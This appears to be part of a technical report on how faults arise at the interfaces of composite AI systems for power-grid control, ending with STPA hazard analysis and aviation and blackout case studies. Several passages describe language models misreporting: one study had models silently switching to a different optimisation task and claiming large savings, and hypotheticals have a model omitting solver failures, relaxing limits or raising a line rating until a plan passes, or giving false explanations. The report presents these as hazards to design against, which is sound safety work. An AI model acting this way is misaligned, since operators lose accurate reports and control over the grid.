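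| EASA concept paper and 2025 proposal | No, until EASA adopts final rules | Defined operating conditions, testing, human oversight | Learning assurance in place of some software evidence | Hybrid AI is in the roadmap, but the detailed objectives cover machine learning |
| SAE/EUROCAE ARP6983/ED-324 | No; a draft at the time of EASA's proposal | Defined use, data quality, testing | A full development process for aviation | No: focuses on machine-learning components |
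| IEC 61508 | Only where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Hazard analysis, testing, safe response to faults | Integrity levels for each safety function | No: written for conventional electronics and software |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Risk analysis, testing, supervision of AI | Classifies AI by technology and by use | Partly: classifies each component, with no rule for combining classes |
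| EU AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight | Legal duties for providers and users | Covers the whole system, with no method for testing its interfaces |

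## How failures arise where components meet

A composite system can give dangerous advice even when every component meets its specification, because a specification covers only what a component should do with its inputs. It seldom covers how the next component will interpret the output, how old the data may be when it arrives, or what an operator will do with the result. Testing each component alone misses the resulting faults. *OptiLoop* (2026), a study of optimisation programs written by language models and meant to work together, found that some errors appeared only when the programs had to coordinate.

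### One name, two meanings

Two components can exchange a number correctly but treat it as different quantities. Because current heats a line, engineers often state the line's limit in apparent power (megavolt-amperes, MVA), which includes reactive power that flows back and forth without doing work. A forecaster may predict only real power, in megawatts (MW). If the 400 in the invented example were an MVA rating and the power factor (the ratio of real to apparent power) were 0.95, the forecast of 395 MW would correspond to 416 MVA. The rule engine would compare 395 with 400 and pass a line that is 4 percent over its limit.

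Time stamps cause similar trouble. If the forecaster works in universal time and the outage schedule uses a local summer time one hour ahead, the causal model places the maintenance outage an hour too late and may rule out the true cause of the rise in flow. Inconsistent names also cause failures, because software compares them letter by letter. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a logic solver that treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated. Similarly, a switching rule about "Line_14" would not apply to a plan that mentions "Line 14", and a rule engine that finds no applicable rule may well report no violation.

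These mismatches tend to produce errors with a regular pattern, such as clustering around a factor of 1,000 or an offset of exactly one hour. They are harder to catch by watching how the system responds to changes. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test LLM-written models by changing a quantity in the problem and checking that the answer moves the right way. For example, more capacity should never make the best plan worse. They proved that changing one quantity at a time cannot expose a coefficient that is wrong by a constant factor, because the answer still moves in the right direction. Swapping all the data of two interchangeable items, such as two generators of the same type, can expose the error, because the best achievable result should stay the same but may change if one item has the wrong unit.

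Perception models, planners, run-time monitors and safety cases may also each encode uncertainty, operating limits and acceptable risk differently (Zou, 2026, *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*). In a power grid, "limit" could mean the continuous rating in one component and a higher 15-minute emergency rating in another.

### Learned concepts that satisfy the rules

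In neuro-symbolic learning, a concept can acquire the wrong meaning during training without anyone making a mistake, unlike units and names, which people choose and can correct. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives accurate answers that comply with its rules, but the concepts behind them are wrong.

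The main example is a car that must stop if it meets a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network extracts the two concepts from a camera image, and a logical layer derives the action. Developers often label only the action, because labelling every concept is expensive. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should, so its accuracy on the action is perfect. Even data covering every combination of lights and pedestrians would not help, because the faulty network and the correct one always choose the same action. The error appears when the rules change. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

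The underlying problem is that several combinations of concepts lead to the same label, so the label doesn't show which combination the network used. For example, a network that learns digits only from their sums could read a 4 as a 3 and a 5 as a 6 and still get 9. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces this ambiguity to symmetries in the rules. If two concepts can be swapped without breaking any rule, training can't distinguish them. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rule "if P, then Q" by never predicting P.

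In a hypothetical power-grid example, a classifier labels a disconnected line as either "out for maintenance" or "tripped on a fault", and the rule engine forbids re-energising it in both cases. If the developers train the classifier only on whether re-energising was allowed, it can confuse the two labels without losing any accuracy. A year later, the utility adds an exception that lets operators try re-energising a line after a fault trip. The classifier then labels a line as tripped while a maintenance crew is working on it, and the rule engine approves a plan to re-energise it.

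*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analysed shortcuts formally, and researchers have since found them in many benchmarks, but Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. They also note that shortcuts do no harm where only the final answer matters. Developers who train components separately can partly guard against shortcuts by testing each concept against labelled examples before connecting the components. They lose this protection if they later fine-tune the whole chain on final outcomes alone.

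### A correct solution to the wrong problem

A language model often translates an operator's request into a form a solver can run, such as a logical formula, a program or a set of arguments for a tool. The solver receives only the translation. Suppose the operator of the invented system asks for a plan that brings the line below 400 MW and keeps the hospital feeder supplied, and the language model leaves out the second condition. The solver finds the cheapest plan, which disconnects the hospital, and correctly labels it optimal. The rule engine passes every step because no general switching rule mentions the hospital.

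*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common errors in translating language into logic. A model may reverse an implication, swap the arguments of a relation, get the scope of a condition wrong or name the wrong entity. When it translates several statements together, it may also invent, omit or contradict some of them. Most of these errors produce well-formed output, so a parser would not catch a model that wrote "move load from line B to line A" when the instruction was "move load from line A to line B".

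*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured such silent failures on 190 retail stock-planning problems, each with many interacting constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that ran and returned a feasible plan in 72.1 percent of cases, but only 22.6 percent of its answers were correct. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 91.1 and 0.5 percent. After the researchers added a structured prompt, automatic checks and repairs, all of Claude's programs ran and 31.1 percent were correct. Because these measures fixed far more crashes than wrong answers, the share of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer without any error message rose from roughly half to more than two-thirds. In a control room, a crash would often be safer than such an undetected error.

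Newer models have replaced both of these, and stock planning is not grid operation, so the percentages won't carry over. The cause will still apply, because a solver's error messages indicate only whether the program runs and has a solution. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that feeding these messages back to the model addresses only the 21 to 31 percent of failures that are pure coding errors. Asking the model to review its own work has a similar weakness. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three rounds of self-review corrected 66.7 percent of the errors that made a program fail or left it without a solution, but only 21.4 percent of those that made it solve the wrong problem.

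Many translation errors are wrong numbers in an otherwise correct optimisation model. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, distinguish choosing the right kind of optimisation problem from entering the right data. When capable language models failed their resource-allocation tests, the formulation still had the right number of variables and constraints in 60.4 to 92.3 percent of cases. Accuracy also fell as the amount of data grew. On three types of problem, GPT-5 dropped from 83 to 68 percent and the smaller GPT-5-Nano from 72 to 11 percent, although the structure of the problems stayed the same. A real grid has thousands of ratings and loads, so a test on a small network is a poor measure of this risk.

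Power systems seem to be a hard case for translation. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 121 expert-written tasks in optimal power flow, the problem of running generators as cheaply as possible within the network's limits. Leading models score above 90 percent on general optimisation benchmarks but below 30 percent on these tasks. Some tasks depend on knowledge the request leaves unstated. For instance, an operator who mentions a heatwave and sagging lines is implying that the line ratings should be lowered. *PFAgent* (2026) notes that general-purpose models also silently change a network's specifications when they write code for power-flow studies.

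Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, found a translation error of this kind in a simulated network. As a test, they told four language models to cut costs by adjusting generator dispatch (the output of running generators) when the dispatch was already the cheapest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reported no gain. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead changed which generators were running, a different task called unit commitment, and reported savings of 36.9 and 34.9 percent. These savings were possible because the network had a large reserve of running generators. The software validated every command against the network but missed the error, because switching off a generator is a valid command. A reviewer should check the translation when a model reports large savings on a dispatch that is already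 the cheapest possible.

The same models also had to find the most critical line outages. All four missed an outage that left the solver with no feasible solution, and Sonnet missed another. Konjicija and Peleš attribute this partly to the prompt listing cost before infeasibility, which led the models to give cost priority.

One defence is to have the model state the problem twice, as mathematics and as code, and then prove that the two versions are equivalent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ORSMT* on 18,204 outputs from the older Qwen2.5 models. The two versions matched in 43.2 percent of outputs, and missing or broken code accounts for much of the shortfall. The check reached a verdict in 9,772 cases, and in 1,905 of those, or about one in five, the two versions described different problems. Even when the versions match, both may leave out part of the real problem, such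 as the hospital.

Mathematicians can also introduce errors when they translate prose into formal statements for a proof checker. If the checker Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but it may differ from the original text. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities of prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Control rooms use a narrower vocabulary than mathematics, so this worst case may matter less there.

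### A forecast that loses its uncertainty

The invented forecast of 395 MW has a standard deviation of 10 MW, so the chance of overload is 31 percent. The rule engine receives only the number 395, which passes its rule of "at most 400 MW". The system therefore accepts a serious risk, even though the forecaster is calibrated and the rule engine has applied its rule correctly.

With a standard deviation of 2 MW, the same forecast would carry a 0.6 percent chance of overload, about 50 times lower. The rule engine would treat both cases alike. To limit the chance of overload to 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the rule would have to cap the forecast at 400 − 1.645 × 10, or about 383.5 MW.

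Optimisation makes the problem worse because a cost-minimising solver often loads a line right up to its limit, since unused capacity costs money. If the solver plans for exactly the line's 400 MW limit and the forecast errors are symmetric, the line will be overloaded half the time. The language model then receives the result "pass" and writes that all lines are within limits, so the operator has no reason to suspect the risk. The utility can find the fault by counting how often forecasts that passed are followed by an overload. If this happens for about 31 of every 100 forecasts that passed at 395 MW, the rule does not account for the forecaster's uncertainty.

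Compact messages between components can drop other information too. In Konjicija and Peleš's system, the language model receives a summary of 15 to 30 lines after each simulation instead of the full output. The models, especially GPT-5.4, used up steps repeatedly requesting network details missing from the summary. A language model can at least request missing information, which a rule with one numerical input cannot do. Konjicija and Peleš's software also includes a solver that evaluates a set of wind scenarios together, which preserves far more of the uncertainty than a single forecast does.

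### A prediction used as if it were an effect

An operator choosing an action needs to know what that action would change. Zou, drawing on the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, argues that safety assurance often depends on this question, which a model built only for prediction may answer wrongly.

In this invented case, a grid is stressed in half of all hours and calm in the rest. When operators expect trouble, they redispatch generation (change generators' output to relieve a line). They do so in 90 percent of stressed hours and 10 percent of calm ones. The table shows the logs for 2,000 hours.

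| Hours | Number | Overloads | Overload rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed, with redispatch | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Stressed, without redispatch | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Calm, with redispatch | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Calm, without redispatch | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| **All hours with redispatch** | **1,000** | **182** | **18.2%** |
| **All hours without redispatch** | **1,000** | **95** | **9.5%** |

Redispatch cuts the overload rate by 60 percent in both stressed and calm hours. But in the combined logs, overloads are nearly twice as frequent in hours with redispatch as in hours without it, because operators mostly redispatch when the grid is already in trouble. A forecaster trained on these logs would correctly predict an overload risk of 18.2 percent for hours with redispatch and 9.5 percent for hours without it. The fault arises when a planner treats these predictions as the effects of acting and not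 acting, and so recommends against redispatch.

To estimate the effect of an action, the planner has to weight stressed and calm hours by how often they occur, and not by how often operators act in them:

- Always redispatching: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%
- Never redispatching: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

The operators' existing practice gives 277 overloads in 2,000 hours, or 13.9 percent. Following the planner's advice would roughly double that.

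This correction works only if the logs record which hours were stressed and nothing else influences both the operators' decision and the risk of overload. If operators also act on unlogged phone calls from a neighbouring utility, the estimate may still be wrong. A warning sign is that a protective action appears to cause the harm it should prevent, especially if the effect changes sign when analysts separate the hours by condition.

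Software presented as causal can make the same mistake. For example, the factory tool of Shyalika and colleagues checks its causal links by comparing logged periods, without any intervention. This check would show a rise of 8.7 percentage points in the redispatch logs. The true effect is a fall of 16.5 points, so a perfect causal estimate would be marked wrong by 25.2 points. Testing causal models properly requires evidence from real interventions or strong assumptions about what the logs contain.

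### Old data, and data the system has changed

Components may read the same grid at different moments. Suppose the maintenance crew in the invented example finishes early and the parallel line returns to service at 13:55. At 14:00 the forecaster uses fresh flow measurements, but the solver still has the network layout from 13:50. The system is then combining flows from after the reconnection with a layout from before it, and the grid was never in that state. Each input was accurate when the system recorded it. A typical sign is a calculated flow that disagrees with the meters just after a switching operation and agrees again a few minutes later.

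Language models add to the delay. In Konjicija and Peleš's system, one call to the model takes 20 to 30 seconds, while a basic power-flow simulation takes about 0.02 seconds. Complete searches took from 12 seconds to nearly 10 minutes. The longest searches would hardly matter for grid planning, but they would use up nearly a third of a 30-minute warning. A system that reads grid data only at the start of such a search could present a plan based on data nearly ten minutes old.

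Their software avoids one kind of stale data by checking results against the limits in the modified network instead of those in the original file. This suits planners, who may want to study the effect of a higher rating. However, one of the language model's 16 commands changes a line's thermal rating. In a control room, a model with the same command could clear an overload by raising the rating from 400 to 420 MW, and the plan would then pass the check. The check therefore needs to confirm that each value comes from a trustworthy source, as well as that it is recent.

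Feedback through retraining works more slowly. Suppose the system recommends redispatch whenever it predicts at least a 30 percent risk of overload. It has learned from earlier logs that half of stressed hours without redispatch end in overload, so it recommends redispatch in every stressed hour. The operators comply, and the overload rate in those hours falls to 20 percent. The developers then retrain the forecaster on these recent hours without including the operators' actions in the data. It learns that stressed hours carry a 20 percent risk, so the system stops recommending redispatch. The overload rate climbs back to 50 percent, and the next retraining starts the cycle again, even though every version of the forecaster fits its training data.

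This failure shows up as a forecast that worsens soon after each retraining, or a risk that rises and falls with the release schedule. In the logs, a warning that prevented an overload looks like a false alarm unless someone recorded the action operators took in response. Even with that record, if operators follow the advice in every stressed hour, the new logs contain no stressed hours without redispatch, and nobody can use them to estimate what would happen if operators did nothing.

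### An explanation that does not match the calculation

In many composite systems, a language model explains advice that other components calculated. Suppose the solver rejects plan A because it would overload a third line, and accepts plan B. The language model tells the operator that plan B was chosen because it needs fewer switching steps. The advice is right, but the explanation is false, though plausible. An operator who has plenty of time for the extra steps, and prefers plan A for some local reason, now sees no danger in choosing it. People use explanations to decide when to depart from advice, so a false explanation can do harm even when the advice is sound.

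Reasoning shortcuts can have this effect without any language model. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car correctly stops for a pedestrian, but its stated reason is a red light that isn't there. Here the explanation matches the calculation, but the calculation contains the wrong concept, so checking the explanation against the system's internal records would not reveal the error.

Common ways of scoring explanations can miss a mismatch between an explanation and the calculation it describes. Shyalika and colleagues scored their assistant's written answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words an answer shares with a reference text. The full system scored 0.91, against 0.56 for a version without its knowledge graph and process ontology. A high score is weak evidence that an explanation follows the calculation. If the reference is "Redispatch lowers the flow on line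 A by 30 MW", an answer with "raises" in place of "lowers" is false but still shares nine of the ten words, so it would score 0.90.

Two language models also graded the assistant's answers against references from experts and manuals. One of the graders, LLaMA3-70B, had written the answers. Neither method compared an explanation with the causal calculation it was supposed to describe.

The numbers in a report are easier to check than the stated reasons. Zhang and colleagues test whether the reported decision is feasible in the solver's model, whether the reported value matches that decision, and whether any feasible decision is better. Checking the reasons requires a different test. If the stated reason for recommending plan B is that it has fewer steps, an assessor can add steps to plan B and run the system again. If the system still recommends plan B, the number of steps was probably not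 the reason, or at least not the only one.

### What explicit interfaces solve, and what they leave open

Most of these faults are easier to find when components exchange labelled values instead of free text. An interface contract is a written statement of what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The contract for the invented forecast would specify the quantity, its unit, the time and network layout it applies to, and its standard deviation. Software can check many of these fields. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) describes a pipeline that checks units, data types and array sizes between the language model and the solver, and sends specific errors back to the language model for repair.

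An explicit interface also helps engineers locate a fault. Li and Hai have the language model first list every quantity in the problem with its role, and then write the optimisation model using only references to that list. A failed test then points to a particular quantity. In one of their sample reports, raising a budget from 200 to 401 made the best result worse, which should be impossible if the model used the budget correctly. Their tests raised no false alarms on correct models, while a threshold-based method like that of Lian and colleagues flagged 54.9 percent of the same models. However, the tests detected only 56.1 percent of the core errors, so a model that passes could easily still be wrong.

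On problems where entering data was the main difficulty, Gao and colleagues improved accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points by supplying the numbers in a structured file. The file came from the benchmark's own correct data, so the gain depends on someone already having the right numbers in the right fields. Grid operators are more likely than most to have them, and because their ratings and network layouts are usually in databases already, it would be a mistake to make a language model copy them from text.

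Consistency between components does not guarantee a correct output. After Zhang and colleagues' repairs, the mathematics and code matched in 88.2 percent of outputs, up from 43.2 percent, but only 40.2 percent both matched and gave the right answer, up from 25.2 percent. If a proposer and its checker both read a wrong rating from the same table, no mismatch will appear at their interface.

A contract covers only the assumptions that someone wrote down. It can require a field called "tripped on a fault", but this does not ensure that the classifier identifies faults correctly. The redispatch logs would pass every check on units and time stamps, because the error is in what the planner infers from them. Feedback is even harder to capture in a contract, because it passes through the operators' decisions and the grid before it returns to the forecaster as training data.

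## Finding interface hazards in the design

Engineers need a systematic way to find the assumptions that belong in an interface contract, preferably before they build anything. A common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a process, whether or not any part has broken. A team can start with just one controller, one command and one process, then add detail as the design develops.

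### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the analysis into four steps. The first is to agree on the losses to prevent. For the invented switching-plan system, these might be injury, damaged equipment and loss of supply. The team then lists the hazards that would lead to these losses in the worst conditions. Three will do for this example:

- H1: A line carries more power than its rating allows.
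- H2: Customers lose supply when nobody meant to disconnect them.
- H3: A line is live while a crew is working on it.

Component faults don't belong on the list of hazards. "The solver uses an old rating" is one possible cause of H1, and naming it this early could distract the team from other causes. The team inverts a hazard to get a constraint, such as "no line may carry more than its rating". It also writes constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway, such as "someone must detect an overload and reduce it".

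In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Arrows for commands point down from a controller to whatever it controls, arrows for feedback point up, and arrows for other information run sideways. The operator is a controller like any other, with a mental model of the grid that may be out of date. In the switching-plan system, the operator sits above the breakers, sends them commands and receives meter readings and alarms. The AI components sit beside the operator because they supply information and can't operate the breakers.

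The diagram shows which messages can be sent, but not whether they arrive or whether anyone obeys them. Drawing it is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. For instance, if no arrow carries breaker positions to the language model, the model selects breakers to open without data on which are already open.

The third step examines each command. According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Suppose a plan would relieve line A, the line heading for overload, by moving a substation with 40 MW of demand to line C. The operator's command to carry out the plan could be unsafe in these ways:

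- Not given: the operator does nothing while line A heads for overload (H1).
- Given: the operator carries out the plan when line C has no room for another 40 MW (H1).
- Wrong order: the operator disconnects the substation from line A before connecting it to line C (H2).
- Stopped too soon: the operator stops halfway and leaves the two lines joined through the substation (H1).

Each entry describes the real state of the grid and leaves out what the operator believes about it. In the fourth step, the team asks how the operator could make the mistake. The operator might overload line C because the solver reported that it had room, and the solver might have been wrong because the language model sent it the wrong load. The cause is then a message between two components, neither of which has broken. The team also looks for safe commands that have no effect, for instance because a breaker sticks.

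### Questioning every message

Most messages in a composite system are neither commands nor feedback. A forecast sent to a causal model is just information, so the third step of STPA passes over it. It comes up only in the fourth step, if someone happens to trace a scenario back that far. A team concerned about interfaces should therefore also list every message and examine each one directly. The invented system has at least these:

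| Sender | Receiver | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Meters and breakers | Forecaster, causal model, solver, operator | Flows and breaker positions |
| Forecaster | Causal model, rule engine | Predicted flow and its uncertainty |
| Causal model | Language model | Likely cause of the overload |
| Language model | Rule engine | Switching steps |
| Language model | Solver | Switching steps and the load to move |
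| Rule engine and solver | Language model, operator | Rule violations and calculated flows |
| Language model | Operator | Plan and summary |
| Operator | Language model | Request, or reasons for rejecting a plan |
| Operator | Breakers | Switching commands |

For each message, the team asks what happens if it is missing, wrong, late, early, out of order or misunderstood. Nine rows and six questions give at least 54 answers. If an answer can't lead to a hazard, the team records why. Otherwise, the team turns it into a requirement that rules it out. For example, "the solver uses a network layout from before the last breaker change" becomes "the solver must reject any plan based on a layout from before the last breaker change".

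Leveson and Thomas invert unsafe commands in the same way. In their aircraft example, "the automatic brake acts too late after touchdown" becomes a requirement to brake within a certain number of seconds. They leave the number blank at first because engineers may not know it early in a project. An interface contract eventually needs a number, though, because nobody can test a requirement for "recent" data.

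### From language model to solver

In the running example, the language model sends the solver a plan to connect the substation to line C and then disconnect it from line A. The message also gives the substation's demand, 40 MW. The forecast flow on line C is 250 MW, so the solver should report 290 MW after the move, which is within the line's 300 MW rating. All figures are invented and exclude power losses.

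Grid solvers often express power as a fraction of a base value. With a base of 100 MW, the language model might write a demand of 80 MW as 0.8. If the solver reads this as 0.8 MW, it reports an ordinary-looking 250.8 MW on a line that is about to carry 330 MW.

An error in the order of the steps can be just as easy to miss. If the language model reverses them, the substation has no supply between the first step and the second. The final state of the grid is the same either way, so a solver that calculates only the final flows would pass the plan. The solver has to calculate the flows after every step. Even when the steps are in the correct order, the substation briefly joins the two lines, and the flow between them could itself be a problem.

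The plan should fail once forecast uncertainty is taken into account. If the forecast for line C has a standard deviation of 10 MW, a forecast of 290 MW leaves about a 16 percent chance of exceeding 300 MW. The plan nearly eliminates the 31 percent risk on line A but creates a new risk about half as large on line C. Limiting that risk to 5 percent, using the same calculation as before, caps the forecast for line C at about 283.5 MW. The operator could then move only 33.5 MW, which is less than the plan requires.

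The contract also has to cover refusals. A solver may find no solution, which can indicate that the planned grid would be unstable. A language model that receives this result might leave it out of the summary, or relax a limit and try again until a plan passes. The language model may also refuse to write a plan, or ask a question instead, and the solver then receives a sentence where it requires a list of steps.

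| Deviation | Possible consequence | Hazard | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: the plan never reaches the solver | The display still shows "pass" from the previous plan | H1 | Plan number: every result carries the number of its plan, and the display reads "not checked" if no result arrives within 30 seconds |
| Wrong: a fraction of the base value in place of megawatts | The solver barely moves any load and passes the plan | H1 | Units: all power in MW, with the unit stated |
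| Wrong: 4 MW in place of 40 | The solver underestimates the flow on line C | H1 | Valid range: 15 to 90 MW for this substation, and within 5 MW of its meter |
| Late: a breaker has changed position since the model wrote the plan | The solver checks a network that no longer exists | H1, H2 | Topology version: a number that changes with every breaker operation and must match the current one |
| Early: the solver runs before the new forecast arrives | The solver uses a demand that is too low | H1 | Time stamp: no forecast older than five minutes |
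| Out of order: the steps are reversed | The substation loses supply partway through | H2 | Sequence: numbered steps, with flows calculated after each one |
| Misunderstood: "limit" means a 15-minute emergency rating | The solver approves a load that the line can't carry for long | H1 | Rating type: stated in the request, with the value taken from the grid database |
| Missing: the forecast has no standard deviation | The solver passes a plan with a 16 percent risk | H1 | Uncertainty: forecast plus 1.645 standard deviations must stay within the rating |
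| Missing: the solver finds no solution, or the model writes no plan | The summary leaves out the problem | H1, H2 | Behaviour on refusal: no verdict counts as a rejection, and the operator sees the solver's own message |

A language model's output varies, so it can't be relied on to meet its side of the contract. It is safer to have a small conventional program fill in the version number and time stamp from the grid database, and to have the solver's side check every field.

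### What a component-by-component analysis misses

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each component can fail and works out the effects. For the solver, the list might include a crash, a loss of power and a wrong answer due to a bug. These failures matter, and a team using STPA would look for them too. But the deviations in the table can all occur while the solver works as designed, so nothing in the solver's list would prompt a team to think of them.

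Leveson and Thomas explain that this approach assumes components behave the same alone as they do together. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not include it. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed in the usual sense.

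The methods differ less in practice. An experienced FMEA team may well list "output in the wrong unit" as a failure. A team using hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), another older method, looks for deviations from the designers' intent, so it would ask some of the same questions.

Leveson and Thomas also write that STPA found everything the older methods did in every comparison, plus many more scenarios, and took much less time and money. They are describing their own method, so their claims are worth checking against measured results. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Mean recall, the share of the expected results that participants found, was 0.443 for STPA, 0.326 for FMEA and 0.231 for fault trees.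 STPA was the slowest, at 116 minutes on average compared with 94 and 88. The experiment supports the claim that STPA finds more but contradicts the claim that it takes less time.

### Two failures as tests of the method

Two failures that investigators have studied in detail can serve as tests. Neither involved modern AI, and both arose largely from messages between conventional systems and their users. These tests are easier than a real analysis because the causes are already known.

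On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, fully complied with international rules, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converted the plan to a European format and added waypoints, the named points along a route. Software at NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, then had to extract the part of the route in UK airspace.

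The software found the point where the flight entered UK airspace and searched the airline's original plan for the exit point. Eurocontrol had added the exit point, so the original plan didn't contain it. The next waypoint was missing too, so the software searched for the one after that, DVL, meaning Deauville in France. The original plan contained a DVL, but it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

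The software shut itself down to avoid sending false data to air traffic controllers. The backup took over, applied the same logic to the same plan and shut down, all in less than 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. It took nearly six hours to restore automatic processing, partly because the log did not show which plan had caused the failure. NATS reported no safety incidents, but the Civil Aviation Authority's review put the number of people affected at more than 700,000 and the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

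Asking how the software could misunderstand a flight plan leads fairly directly to this failure. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation, and the industry knew about the problem. A contract could have required a position with every waypoint name and an exit after the entry. It could also have required the software to set aside any plan it couldn't process, name it in the log, pass it to staff and carry on. Asking the same question about the backup would have shown that it didn't protect against a plan the primary couldn't process.

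Six conditions combined to cause the failure. NATS considers that combination extremely difficult to predict, and the system had processed more than 15 million plans before it occurred. That is a reasonable defence of the testing, but nobody needed to predict the combination to write a rule for setting aside unreadable plans. NATS also points out that the software could not simply ignore a plan, because controllers need accurate data on every flight, but passing the plan to staff would have met that need.

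The analysis alone might not have prevented the failure. NATS had written a design guide with logic that would have handled this flight plan, but it had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement, and the manufacturer missed the logic for this flight plan when writing the code. Each contract term therefore has to become a requirement with its own test.

In the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada, operators lost two sources of information without realising it. The first was a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to calculate its condition. The Midwest grid coordinator, MISO, relied on it for early warnings. At about 12:15 it stopped giving usable results because its model showed a disconnected line as still in service. To fix the problem, an analyst stopped the program from running automatically every five minutes.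 The analyst got a good result at 13:00, then went to lunch and forgot to turn the automatic runs back on.

Nobody noticed until about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because its model did not show that another line had disconnected at 14:02. It was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stalled shortly after 14:14. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The servers paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms stayed frozen. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines touched trees and disconnected. Other control centres phoned with warnings, but the operators discounted them because their own screens showed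 nothing wrong.

Two of the six questions fit these failures well. If an alarm message is missing, the operator sees the same screen as when all is well. Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller can assume a default value when feedback is absent. A contract could require the alarm software to send a regular signal and the display to show a warning when the signal stops. If an estimate is late, the operator needs to know its age and which network layout it used. At 14:40, MISO's last good estimate was 100 minutes old.

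NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces the causes to decisions and inaction by people and organisations. It explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This is a good argument for including the IT department in the control structure, since much of the damage resulted from its failure to notify the operators. But a list of messages between programs would not have revealed the overgrown trees that also contributed to the blackout.

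### Applying STPA to AI systems

STPA needs some adaptation when a controller has learned its behaviour. *RL-STPA* (2026) applies STPA to reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and argues that analysts must reinterpret the steps because a trained neural network does not map onto them as clearly as an engineered component does. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help safety staff find AI-specific causes at each point in a control loop. The paper covers one simple arrangement and leaves out systems with several AI agents or with controllers that combine people and AI. The prompts should therefore help more with a single component of a composite system than with the interactions between components.

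Some of the resulting constraints would be useful in a control room. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards always match the abilities of the AI in use. If the AI's abilities exceed the safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI. In the grid example, this would apply if a supplier replaced the language model with one that could issue more commands. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which describes an AI tool to help operators track hydrogen leaks, presents STPA as a complement to traditional hazard analysis.

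Language models can also carry out the analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested models from five suppliers, which identified between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Their software creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents a model from skipping a command, but it can't add a controller missing from the diagram.

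They also ran STPA on the tool itself. The hazards included unlogged model calls, reports sent with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. A utility that uses one language model to find hazards in another's interfaces should take the last hazard seriously.

The measured agreement between models depends heavily on how their items are matched. The first method compared identifiers, so it showed total disagreement when models had only given the same controller different names. Tetteh and colleagues then matched items by shared words, but this missed many paraphrases and gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. They treat the rates from matching by meaning as an upper bound, so the true level of agreement is quite uncertain.

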